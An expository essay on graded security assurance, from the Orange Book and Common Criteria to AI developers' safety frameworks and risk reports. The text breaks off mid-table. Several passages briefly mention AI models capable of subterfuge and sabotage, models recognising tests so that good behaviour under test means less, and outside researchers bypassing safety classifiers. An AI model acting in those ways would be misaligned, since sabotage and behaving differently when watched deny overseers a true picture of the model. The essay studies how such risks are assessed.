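# Graded assurance levels from trusted systems evaluation as a model for certifying AI systems

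## The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

Graded assurance means rating a computer system by how thoroughly an independent body has checked its maker's claims about it. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system does what its maker says. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, set the pattern. Evaluators used it to sort commercial systems into seven classes according to how far the government could trust them with secrets. The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced it in the late 1990s and is still in use. People who want to certify AI systems by level can therefore learn from about four decades of experience, much of it disappointing.

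### Mixed clearances on one machine

In the 1960s defence agencies protected classified computing mostly by locking the machine in a vault and running one job after another. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from terminals, ended that arrangement. Steven Lipner worked on the Air Force's early security projects and later reviewed the Orange Book before its release. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), he describes two requests that had reached the Air Force's researchers by late 1970. The Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission, wanted to process both kinds of work on the same mainframe while people with no security clearance were logged in. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would then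 run on Top Secret data.

A task force led by the computer scientist Willis Ware had already studied the general problem and concluded in a 1970 report that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a system open to uncleared users.

Marvin Schaefer, one of the main contributors to the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the "tiger teams" who tried to break into operating systems in the 1970s always seemed to succeed. Even after a vendor had corrected every flaw one team found, a new team usually got in, often through a completely different kind of weakness. A clean test result was poor evidence of security because it might reflect only the limits of the testers' time or imagination. More testing could not settle whether a shared machine was safe, so the system needed a design that people could analyse.

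### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

That design came from a panel that met for the Air Force in 1972 and whose report carries James Anderson's name. Its central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program (a "subject") to reach a file or device (an "object") against rules about who may do what.

The panel required the mechanism to have three properties. It had to be tamper-proof, since anyone who could alter it could switch off the rules. The system had to invoke it every time, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same requirements. And it had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel reasoned that the system's security consists of this mechanism, so there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the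 mechanism works in all cases.

"Small enough" proved to be poor wording. Schaefer calls it a misconception that smallness implies simplicity. Some companies of the period capped the length of their software modules, so their programmers split long routines across modules, which made the whole harder to follow. In 1982 the Orange Book's drafters changed the wording to ask for a mechanism of "sufficiently simple organization and complexity".

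The rules that the mechanism enforced came in two kinds. Under discretionary access control, users decide who else may see their files. Under mandatory access control, the system attaches a label to every subject and object, and no ordinary user can waive what follows from the labels. A label has a level L (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories C, such as particular projects. For a subject s and an object o, the Department of Defense laid down these conditions:

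- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o) and C(s) includes every category in C(o);
- s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o) and C(o) includes every category in C(s).

The condition on writing, which is less obvious than the condition on reading, stops a person working at Top Secret from writing to a Secret file. It is meant to defeat the Trojan horse, a program that someone runs in good faith and that secretly copies whatever it can read. If the program runs at Top Secret, it cannot write the copy to a file at a lower level. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a government-funded research centre, turned such rules into a mathematical model and proved that a system which starts in a secure state and changes only by these rules stays secure.

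The proof was less reassuring in practice. As Lipner reports, systems built strictly on the model were unusable without exceptions for certain "trusted processes", and critics pointed out that these exceptions undermined the model's soundness.

In an ordinary operating system, the code that enforces such rules is scattered. The Department of Defense therefore introduced a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware, firmware and software on which enforcement of the security policy depends. Anything outside it can be faulty, or even malicious, without breaking the protection. In a system designed for security from the start, the trusted computing base may be a small kernel. In a commercial system with security features added later, it may include nearly the whole operating system, and evaluators can do little more than test it. No test of something so complex can be exhaustive,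 so the department put such systems in the lower classes. A system's grade therefore depended largely on how much of it a buyer had to take on trust.

### The seven classes

In earlier projects, the government had paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s, before the Orange Book appeared, Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, steered the department towards evaluating products that computer companies already sold. The Orange Book's criteria were meant to give buyers a standard for judging these products and manufacturers a guide to what to build. Procurement officers could also require a particular class in a contract.

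The classes run from least to most trustworthy:

- **D, minimal protection:** evaluators examined the system and it failed to meet the requirements of any higher class.
- **C1, discretionary security protection:** users can keep others from accidentally reading or destroying their files, in a setting where everybody cooperates and works at the same level of sensitivity.
- **C2, controlled access protection:** individual logins and an audit trail make each user answerable for what he or she does.
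- **B1, labeled security protection:** the system labels its data and enforces mandatory access control, and the developer states the security policy at least informally.
- **B2, structured protection:** mandatory control extends to every subject and object, the policy model is formal, and the developer searches for covert channels, which are hidden routes by which information can leak.
- **B3, security domains:** the trusted computing base meets all the requirements of a reference monitor and excludes code that security does not need.
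- **A1, verified design:** the features are those of B3, with mathematical specification and verification of the design on top.

Each step up to B3 thus added security features and demanded more evidence about them, and a single grade covered both.

The evaluators were civil servants and people from federally funded research centers. They worked on behalf of the Computer Security Center (later the National Computer Security Center), which the Department of Defense had set up within the National Security Agency in 1981. A vendor could begin confidential talks while the product was still being designed, and the formal evaluation started once the product and its documentation were complete. The vendor handed over design documents and source code. The team reran the vendor's tests and then devised its own attacks, at least five for a system in division C, fifteen in division B and twenty-five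 in division A. The center then published a report and entered the product, with its class, on an Evaluated Products List.

Evaluation results could surprise even well-informed vendors. An early draft of the criteria named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe data, as a likely candidate for C2, but in 1984 it received a C1. According to Lipner, the available documents give no reason, but discussion at the time centred on "object reuse", the requirement that a newly created file must not contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and received a C2. A product could miss a class because it lacked one required feature, however good the rest of it was.

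The main customer was the government. The Department of Defense made the criteria mandatory for its technical security evaluations, and a 1987 national policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The Orange Book expected banks and other businesses to want mandatory access control as well, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not.

The evaluators assessed a product apart from any particular site, application or set of users, and the class they assigned did not authorize anyone to use it. Before an agency could process classified data on the product, a separate official, the Designated Approving Authority, had to weigh its class along with the sensitivity of the data, the clearances of the users, the physical security of the building and many other factors.

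### Why the Common Criteria replaced it

The National Computer Security Center evaluated only US vendors' products. Other countries responded with their own schemes, and many adopted a common set of rules, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic now had to have the same product evaluated twice. Governments began talks on a joint scheme in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade the Common Criteria had replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Participating countries accept one another's certificates within agreed limits.

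The standard is also published as ISO/IEC 15408. A companion volume, the Common Evaluation Methodology, lists what an evaluator must check for each requirement. Participating governments published a version as the Common Criteria (2022), which has five parts: a general model, a catalogue of security functions, a catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for writing evaluation methods, and ready-made packages of requirements. The newest edition of the first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), dates from May 2026. The new edition of the packages, which iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) summarises, keeps the seven-step scale of assurance.

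The Orange Book prescribed the features for each class, whereas under the newer Common Criteria, the vendor states what its product does and an evaluator checks that statement. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains the terms used in this process from the perspective of a former tester of network products in a commercial laboratory.

The *target of evaluation* is the part of a product inside the evaluation boundary. Everything outside that boundary is the operational environment, which evaluators assume works properly. The *security target* is the document in which the vendor sets the boundary and makes its claims, and evaluators examine exactly what it contains. A *protection profile* is a shared set of requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls or smart cards, which individual security targets can adopt. An accredited *evaluation laboratory*, usually a private company that the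 vendor picks and pays, examines the product. A *national scheme*, which is a government body or works under one, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

How deeply the laboratory digs depends on the Evaluation Assurance Level, or EAL. The part of the Common Criteria (2022) that defines the packages gives seven:

- **EAL1, functionally tested:** the laboratory tests the product as customers receive it, with no need for the developer's help.
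- **EAL2, structurally tested:** the developer also supplies a basic description of the design and the results of its own tests.
- **EAL3, methodically tested and checked:** evaluators look further into the design and check the security of the place where the developer works.
- **EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed:** the source code comes into the examination.
- **EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested:** the developer describes the design in a restricted notation with defined meanings, and shows that the code is well structured.
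- **EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested:** the developer adds a formal model of the security policy.
- **EAL7, formally verified design and tested:** the design description itself becomes mathematical.

Each level provides more assurance than the one below it, either by making a requirement stricter or by adding a new one. The steps are uneven. For example, the standard grades the search for weaknesses from 1 to 5, and EAL1 to EAL7 require grades 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, so EAL3 requires no harder a search than EAL2.

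A vendor may also augment a level by adding a requirement or substituting a stricter one, provided it can justify the addition, but it may not remove any. One common addition is flaw remediation, the developer's procedures for handling defects found after release, which none of the seven levels includes. National schemes have some freedom in how they use the scale, and the US scheme has replaced it with protection profiles.

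### One firewall, from security target to certificate

Suppose a fictional company, Halden Networks, wants an EAL4 certificate for version 4.2 of the software on its H2 firewall. Halden first defines what the evaluation will cover. It includes the packet filter, the event log and the encrypted connection that administrators use to manage the device. It leaves out the virtual private network, which lets staff connect from home, because it bought that component from another firm and cannot produce design evidence for it. Password checking for administrators is also left out, because the H2 relies on the customer's own directory server for it. The evaluation treats that server as part of the operational environment and assumes that it checks passwords properly.

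Halden then writes the security target. A protection profile for firewalls supplies most of the requirements, and the company fills in the specifics, stating that the H2 blocks any traffic that no rule permits, records every blocked connection, and accepts management connections only if they use one of twelve named combinations of encryption methods.

The laboratory first evaluates the security target to see whether its claims are coherent and match the profile. An error in the boundary is best caught at this stage, because the rest of the evaluation depends on it. The laboratory then reviews the documents. It returns Halden's first description of the firewall's interfaces because the marketing staff had compiled it from data sheets, and it explains what the product is for but not what each interface does. The laboratory also wants proof that the software image it is testing is version 4.2.

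Then an evaluator unpacks an H2 and follows Halden's installation guide to put the device in its *evaluated configuration*, the exact version and settings the certificate will cover. For the H2, this means turning off a cloud dashboard and two outdated protocols. If following the guide does not produce this configuration, the laboratory sends the guide back as well, because customers could not reproduce what the laboratory tested.

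The evaluator only now starts testing the firewall, offering it one encryption method at a time and recording which ones it accepts. The security target lists twelve, but the H2 accepts nine. Patel gives this mismatch as an example of a recurring failure and blames it mostly on carelessness, with vendors copying claims from an older product or writing them from a specification sheet instead of the software they ship. Halden deletes the three missing methods from the security target, and the amended document goes through review again. The evaluator also checks whether the firewall refuses a connection when presented with a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates, studies the source code, and looks for known and new weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

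The laboratory records all of this in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the national scheme. The scheme's reviewers ask questions, receive further evidence and then issue the certificate. They publish the security target and a shorter certification report. The detailed technical report stays confidential, so a buyer can read what Halden claimed but has to rely on the scheme's judgment of most of the evidence.

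### What the certificate claims

The certificate is the scheme's claim that an accredited laboratory examined version 4.2 of the H2, in its evaluated configuration, against the requirements in its security target. The scheme also claims that the laboratory followed the Common Evaluation Methodology to the depth of EAL4, and that the scheme reviewed the laboratory's work.

The laboratory looked for vulnerabilities in the H2 with the effort that EAL4 prescribes, so the certificate does not guarantee that there are none, and a more determined attacker may find some that the laboratory missed. The certificate also does not cover version 4.3, even if Halden changed only a few lines to fix a flaw. If an administrator switches the cloud dashboard back on, the device is no longer in the evaluated configuration and the certificate no longer applies to it.

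The boundary matters just as much and is easier to overlook. A company that buys the H2 mainly so that its staff can connect from home might assume from the certificate that evaluators checked the virtual private network, but they did not. As Patel points out, a product can carry a certificate even if evaluators never examined its most-used features, and a buyer can find out only by reading the security target.

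## Levels of danger, of protection and of assurance

The "EAL4" grade on the certificate of Halden's firewall indicates how thoroughly a laboratory checked Halden's claims. It doesn't measure how strong the firewall is, because Halden wrote the claims. It also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause, because that depends on what the buyer puts behind the firewall. Proposals to certify AI systems by level often confuse these three quantities.

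A danger level measures how much harm a system could do or enable. A protection level measures how strong the safeguards on the system are meant to be. An assurance level measures how thoroughly somebody has checked the claims about the system. Any one of them can be high while the other two are low.

### A well-checked printer and an unchecked server

Suppose Halden also makes an office printer, and its security target contains only the claim that the printer erases its stored copy of a document after printing it. Halden asks for EAL6. The laboratory receives a formal model of the erasure policy, a semi-formal design and the source code, and its evaluators attack the erasure function with considerable skill. The claim holds, so the scheme issues the certificate. The printer now has high assurance but very little protection, because anybody on the office network can still read a document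 while it waits in the print queue, which Halden made no claim about.

Now suppose that two engineers at a hospital build a server for patient records. They encrypt every record, keep the keys in separate hardware and put the administrators on their own network. Skilled attackers would fail to get in. But no outsider has examined the server, so a second hospital that wants to buy a copy has only the engineers' word that it is secure. The second hospital could not tell this server from one that has the same features but handles keys in a way that would let attackers in. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that users see security functions directly, as login screens and access rules, whereas assurance often has no visible mechanism. An assurance rating expresses an evaluator's degree of confidence.

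Danger can vary while protection and assurance stay the same. The printer's open queue matters little in a primary school but a great deal in an embassy, even with the same safeguards and certificate. With an AI model, more of the danger comes from the product itself. A model that can help someone make a pathogen has that ability wherever it runs, so AI developers try to grade the danger of the model itself. The Orange Book did not grade products that way. It treated danger as a matter of what secrets a machine held and who could reach it, and separate guidance used that danger to set the required class.

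### Why the Orange Book used one scale

The Orange Book thus left danger out of its classes but combined protection and assurance in them. Its drafters chose this combination deliberately, after an argument. As Schaefer recalls, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had proposed a small number of strictly ordered levels, each containing all the requirements of the one below. Another MITRE report, by Anne-Marie Claybrook, proposed that developers pick from separate lists of policies, mechanisms and assurance requirements, according to their product's purpose. Supporters of Claybrook's approach pointed out that a system that only processes fixed transactions, with no remote users, does not need everything that a general-purpose system at the same level must have.

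Roger Schell, the Air Force colonel who was deputy director of the Computer Security Center, won the argument for the single scale. He had spent years in defence procurement, and he said that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot judge which of several designs suits an application. They needed a short, ordered list from which they could demand "this class or higher". The drafters modelled the labels on bond ratings. Because the classes in each division are numbered upwards from 1, nobody could later add a weaker class below the first.

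The ladder of classes made some odd placements unavoidable. The drafters wanted owners to be able to name people who must *not* see a file, but this modest feature appears only at B3. According to Schaefer, his colleague Dan Edwards reasoned that B3 was the only class left for it. B1 was supposed to add only labels, B2 was already difficult because of covert channels, A1 was to add only formal methods, and the audit requirement was enough of a burden at C2. A buyer who wanted to require the feature by specifying a class therefore had to require at least B3, and with it a system built around something close to a security kernel.

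The steps between classes also added different kinds of requirements. Sandhu's lecture slides, *The Orange Book*, tabulate what each class added. Moving from C1 to C2 brought new functions, such as auditing and the clearing of reused storage. Moving from B3 to A1 added no functions, only proof, testing, tighter control of changes and trusted distribution. Sandhu argues that a single linear rating cannot represent both functionality and assurance. Assurance can plausibly be ranked from less to more, but functionality has many dimensions, since a system may be good at secrecy and poor at keeping data accurate.

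Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a retrospective by a security specialist, makes a more practical complaint. He writes that the bundles were well thought out but suited only monolithic operating systems whose owners wanted to keep several levels of classified data apart. Separating classified data does require high assurance, but products can need high assurance for other purposes, and the makers of those products had no suitable class to aim at.

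### How ITSEC took the scale apart

France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the common European criteria, *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), to replace their separate national rules. Under these criteria, the sponsor of an evaluation (usually the vendor) chooses the security functions and writes them into a security target. The evaluator then grades confidence in those functions on a separate scale from E0, inadequate, to E6. For sponsors who did not want to start from nothing, the document offers ten example sets of functions. Five of them correspond to Orange Book classes, so a pair of ratings can reproduce the old scale:

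| Orange Book class | ITSEC set of functions | ITSEC level of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| D | none | E0 |

The top two rows share one set of functions, so ITSEC has no F-A1.

ITSEC also allowed new combinations of functions and assurance levels. IBM could have left the clearing of reused storage out of RACF's security target and sought E2 for the functions RACF did have, instead of dropping a whole class because one function was missing. ITSEC says some combinations would not normally be appropriate, such as low confidence in functions meant to keep military secrets apart, but it leaves that judgement to the people involved.

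They also divided assurance into *correctness* and *effectiveness*. Correctness, which the E levels grade, is confidence that the developer implemented the functions properly. Effectiveness is confidence that those functions together meet the product's security objectives. As part of assessing effectiveness, the evaluator rates the strength of the mechanisms against direct attack as basic, medium or high.

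Requiring effectiveness does not rule out Halden's printer, because the sponsor also sets the objectives. If the only objective is that no printed document stays in storage, erasure is an effective way to meet it.

ITSEC has a way of grading evidence that is useful for AI because it doesn't fix the content of the evidence in advance. The criteria use three verbs for what the sponsor must supply. To "state" is to give the relevant facts, to "describe" is to give the facts and list their characteristics, and to "explain" is to do both and add a justification. A higher level can require an explanation where a lower one accepts a statement, whatever the product.

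### What the Common Criteria kept

The Common Criteria kept security functions separate from assurance, so an EAL contains only assurance requirements. According to *Common Criteria Certification*, a guide from the UK's scheme, the earlier Orange Book gave the market real functional standards for operating systems but was cumbersome to adapt to new needs, while ITSEC, another predecessor, prescribed only the assurance activities and could cover almost anything.

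The Common Criteria did not keep the two European distinctions within assurance in the same form. ITSEC's requirements for effectiveness were the same from E1 to E6. The Common Criteria tied the search for weaknesses to the EAL, so a high EAL gives some indication of how capable an attacker the product withstood, but only for the functions in the security target.

Separation had a drawback that its supporters had not expected. According to Faigin, people used to the Orange Book assumed that every evaluated product protected its passwords and kept its processes apart, because the old classes required it. The Common Criteria no longer made those requirements explicit, and he asks whether anybody still tests for them. Standard protection profiles have since begun bundling requirements again, and he welcomes the care taken in choosing which functions belong together. But he is concerned that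 profile writers tend to ask for whatever assurance is achievable, rather than what the functions need in their intended setting.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

AI developers have written their own systems of levels since 2023, mostly as voluntary policies. These systems are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of those discussed here, and its revisions repeat part of the Orange Book's history.

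The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted both models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. "ASL-3" could mean either a model with certain dangerous abilities or the set of precautions for such a model, so one label covered both danger and protection. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and listed separately the capability thresholds at which each set would be required. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance, explaining that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Sandhu objected to a single scale for functionality for much the same reason.

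According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

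Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. For this reason, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is that it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In other cases, the company says it would strongly consider pausing. In a list reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,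 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Anthropic's shorthand for the first two is CB-1 and CB-2.

- CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
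- CB-2 covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a *novel* weapon, one whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.
- The threshold for high-stakes misalignment covers models with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later catastrophe much more likely.
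- The threshold for automated research covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years of advances arrive in one, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, vetting of users who receive exemptions, rewards for outsiders who bypass the classifiers, and controls against model theft. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe existing safeguards. For future models, it found lists of required controls too rigid and prefers to specify what kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

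The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, receive the assessment afterwards. It needs their approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

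The main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the tests of each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. The policy requires full external review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusion. The Trust may also ask for a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

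### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create new routes to such harm. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

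OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and under the 2025 text the company must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Staff collect evidence from automated tests and slower expert studies, and write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside testers take part when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

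The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are separate levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and certain forms of misalignment. The company runs "early warning" tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. One of Google's own governance bodies must accept the safety case before general release. A model that reaches any Critical Capability Level also needs a matching degree of protection against theft, which Google DeepMind sets using a scale from RAND, a US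 research institute.

That scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The five security levels correspond to five kinds of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 means withstanding criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 those agencies' top-priority operations. The scale closely resembles ITSEC's basic, medium and high strength of mechanisms.

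RAND's levels grade only protection. The report recommends measures for each level, but no model capability triggers a level, and RAND does not award them. A developer or regulator has to decide which level a model needs and whether the company has reached it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by a second RAND team, examines how seven US compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, determine whether companies comply. It lists security requirements and the verification of compliance as separate elements, and finds that regimes in which either is weak have more frequent gaps in the security that firms actually adopt.

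### Two decisions of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began to release the model under two sets of protections, although the danger level was the same for both. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

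Under the 2025 framework, the announcement meant that OpenAI had judged that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, decided what safeguards a Critical model requires, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders have some reason to accept the first judgement on the company's word. A Critical rating brings restrictions and delay, so OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating, although a frightening rating can also serve as an advertisement. Outsiders have less reason to accept the judgement that the safeguards suffice, because the company stood to profit from it. The Orange Book and its successors brought in an independent evaluator for this kind of claim.

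Anthropic based its decision the same month on its conclusion that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Had the model reached CB-2, the danger level would have risen sharply, but Anthropic's own planned level of protection would have risen only somewhat. For a CB-2 model, the company plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and it would identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It recommends a much larger step for the industry. At CB-2, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to steal the model, which would probably take security of about SL4.

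It is also hard to show that a model has not crossed such a line. CB-2 depends on whether the model could enable a funded team to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and nobody can safely test this from start to finish. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a similar problem in February with its threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

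Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2. In May 2026, four months before the decision on Opus 5.5, it revised the threshold to follow the threat more closely. The revision may well have improved the threshold, but "below CB-2" in September need not mean what it meant in April. The Orange Book had the same problem while it was in draft. According to Schaefer, the center evaluated several products against successive drafts, and vendors at first insisted that their reports name the draft used. They changed their minds when they realised that a rating against anything but the published standard would look like a failure to meet it.

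### Do risk reports supply assurance?

On the evidence so far, the developers' frameworks grade danger (High and Critical, CB-1 and CB-2, the Critical Capability Levels) and protection (ASL-3, SL4), but none grades assurance. Their defenders can reasonably reply that developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and their results, and also write risk reports and safety cases. These documents are meant to give readers justified confidence, which is what assurance means, and they are often longer and franker than anything firewall vendors have released.

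Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports this. Its chapter on misalignment divides the case into eight main claims, some with several supporting claims. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely. The limitations section acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour under test less informative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Under the Common Criteria, the detailed evaluation report stays confidential, so the public would probably never have learned of such a dispute.

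The frameworks therefore provide some assurance, but not in a graded and independent form. When Anthropic calls an outcome "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", it is grading its own confidence in a conclusion, whereas an EAL indicates how much work an outside evaluator did to check one. Readers have no comparable measure for risk reports, so when they compare reports from two companies, they cannot tell whether the longer one reflects deeper scrutiny or just more writing.

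Developers supply the evidence for the reports themselves, which is acceptable as long as someone else scrutinizes it and does further work where needed. ITSEC evaluations also relied on evidence from the sponsor. Above E1, the evaluator mainly checked tests and analyses that the sponsor had already done, and added his own work to audit them, fill gaps and look for vulnerabilities.

An entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how assurance works when independent evaluation is not required. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It planned to measure success with a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the reward programmes it had run between April and September, and recorded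 the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The work may be sound, but the company chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself. An independent evaluator would at least have rerun some of the attacks.

Even the compulsory external review in version 3.4 does not entitle reviewers to test the model, and in that respect it is shallower than a Common Criteria evaluation. The laboratory that examined Halden's firewall had both the device and its source code. Under version 3.4, reviewers receive the Risk Report with almost nothing removed, and the company expects to spend some time on their questions. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

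When Anthropic abandoned prespecified tests in 2024, it explained that they might miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This is a strong argument against a fixed list of tests, but a much weaker one against a fixed depth of checking. ITSEC's distinction between stating, describing and explaining would work for any model and any test. An assurance level for AI could similarly specify who does the checking, for how long and with what access, while leaving the choice of tests to people who know the current models.

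Anthropic seems to accept much of this. Version 3.4 warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and suggests that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place "and how they test them". His proposals go further than the company's policy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require testing of frontier models by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and regulators to have the power to block a release. Such evaluators could examine a company briefly or for months, from its documents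 alone or with full access to its systems. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed a scale for such differences, with four AI Assurance Levels that grade how rigorous an audit of a frontier AI developer is.

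## Matching the required level to the risk

A buyer who has a scale of assurance still has to decide which level to require. The Orange Book gave no rule for this, so in June 1985 the Computer Security Center published two companion documents, known as the Yellow Books. *Computer Security Requirements* (DoD Computer Security Center, 1985) contains the rule, and *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (Neugent and Olson, 1985) explains the reasoning behind it.

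### The risk index

The rule measures the gap between what a machine holds and what its users may see. Top Secret files are fairly safe on a machine whose users are all cleared to read them, and much less safe if some users are not. The center rated both sides of the gap from 0 to 7:

| Rating | Least-cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncleared | Unclassified |
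| 1 | Uncleared, but authorized to see sensitive unclassified information | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret with categories, at most one of them containing Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories containing Secret data |
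| 6 | Authorized for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of them containing Secret or Top Secret data |
| 7 | Authorized for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories containing Secret or Top Secret data |

A category counts only if some of the users lack access to it. Top Secret data without categories is rated 5, two steps above Secret, because the government expected the loss of Secret data to cause "serious" damage to national security and the loss of Top Secret data to cause "exceptionally grave" damage.

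If Rmin is less than Rmax, the calculation is a subtraction:

Risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Otherwise the index is 0, or 1 if the machine holds a category that some users are not allowed to see. The center made one exception. The ordinary Top Secret clearance is rated 4 and plain Top Secret data is rated 5, which would give an index of 1. The center set the index to 0 in this case because these users are cleared for everything on the machine.

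A second table turns the index into a minimum class:

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
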